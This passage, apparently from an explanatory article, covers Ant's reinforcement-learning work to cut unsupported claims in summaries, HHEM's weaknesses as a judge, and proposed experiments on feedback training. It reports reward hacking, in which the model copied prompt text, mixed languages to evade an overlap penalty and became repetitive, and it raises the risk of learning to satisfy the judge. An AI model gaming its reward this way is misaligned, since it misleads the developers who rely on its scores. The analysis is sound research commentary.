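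In the second stage, Ant rewarded the model for staying faithful to its sources. Zhu and colleagues added to the reward each time the model found a way around it:

| Reward | Problem that followed |
|---|---|
| Based on HHEM scores | The model copied text from the prompt word for word |
| With a penalty for overlapping phrases | It mixed Chinese and English, which got past the overlap check |
| With a requirement to stay in one language | It fell into repetitive patterns |
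| With a penalty for repetition | This was the final version |

Roit and colleagues had expected copying as a side effect, and here the researchers saw it during training. They noticed the copied and mixed-language text because both are easy to see. A summary that left out the difficult half of an article would also score well on HHEM, but the omission would be much harder to notice.

The training slightly weakened the model's other abilities. Its average over a set of general tests fell from 79.3 to 78.7. Its coding score fell from 80.9 to 79.1 and its score on difficult science questions from 66.6 to 65.4, while its mathematics score hardly changed. None of these tests measures whether its summaries became shorter or less informative. AntTech, the company's technology publication, warns in *How Reinforcement Learning Cuts Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that a badly specified reward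 can reduce creativity, variety and fluency.

The 0.6% rate warrants caution because Ant used HHEM both to train the model and to measure the result. HHEM-2.1-Open missed more than nine in ten of the faulty summaries in FaithBench when it scored each summary as a whole. Training against such a judge teaches a model to avoid the errors the judge detects, but does not penalise the others. Ant also trained the model to summarise articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection, the source of most of Vectara's original test documents. The training may therefore have used the same kind of article and the same judge as the test.

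The company's accounts differ on how much HHEM contributed to the reward. AntTech names a language model as the main source, with extra penalties for stiff or copied text. It also says the team kept questions on which the model often failed and dropped those that were very easy or very hard. This makes sense under GRPO, because a question that always gets the same reward provides no training signal. The 2026 paper describes a language-model judge in its main text and HHEM in an appendix. If a different model supplied most of the reward, the result on HHEM is more impressive.

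Finix also ranked first on Vectara's new leaderboard, which uses longer, private articles, so its advantage seems to extend beyond the documents it was trained on. But the judge was still a version of HHEM, so the result doesn't rule out that Finix learned to write in a way that HHEM in particular scores highly.

Outside Vectara's test, Ant ran a double-blind comparison of the larger INS-S1 and an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size on real customer questions. Ant had given both models the same kind of extra training for its business. INS-S1 had a factuality rate of 92.5%, against 89.6% for the ordinary model. Its share of answers that were not factual was therefore 7.5% rather than 10.4%, a reduction of a little over a quarter, while the rate HHEM measured for the smaller model fell by almost four-fifths. The two reductions aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ,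 but a smaller reduction on customer questions is what one would expect if part of the gain on HHEM came from learning to satisfy the judge. INS-S1's answers were slightly longer, averaging 262 in Ant's length measure, compared with 258 for the ordinary model.

These projects at least weaken the idea that unsupported claims persist because models can't avoid them. Ant lowered an existing model's measured rate of such claims by training it on grounding, without asking raters to get better at checking facts.

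### Why leaderboards cannot isolate feedback training

Measuring the effect of feedback training requires comparing the same model just before and just after it. Leaderboards almost always list the finished model, which has gone through imitation training, feedback training and often further training for reasoning or tool use. A better score could therefore come from any of these stages or from a better base model.

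Adding base models to the leaderboards would not solve this. A base model continues text and may not attempt the task. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity. If a model replied this way when asked to summarize an article, a judge could count the reply as an unsupported summary, even though the model had misunderstood the request rather than the article. Part of the gap between GPT-3's 41% and the imitation models' 8% may exist because the imitation models had learned to do the task.

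To measure the effect of feedback training, a developer could save copies of a model that already follows instructions before and after that training. Both copies would summarise the same documents at the same length, and careful readers would label the summaries. To test the rater explanation, the developer could then train two further copies on the same pairs of responses. One copy's raters would see the document and the responses, as usual, while the other's would also see every unsupported claim marked.

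If the copy trained with marked errors made far fewer unsupported claims, raters had been missing errors that they would have punished if they had noticed them. If the two copies made equally many, and raters had often chosen responses with marked errors, the cause would be the raters' preferences. If raters had rejected the marked errors but the model kept making them, the likely cause would be the reward model or the later training.
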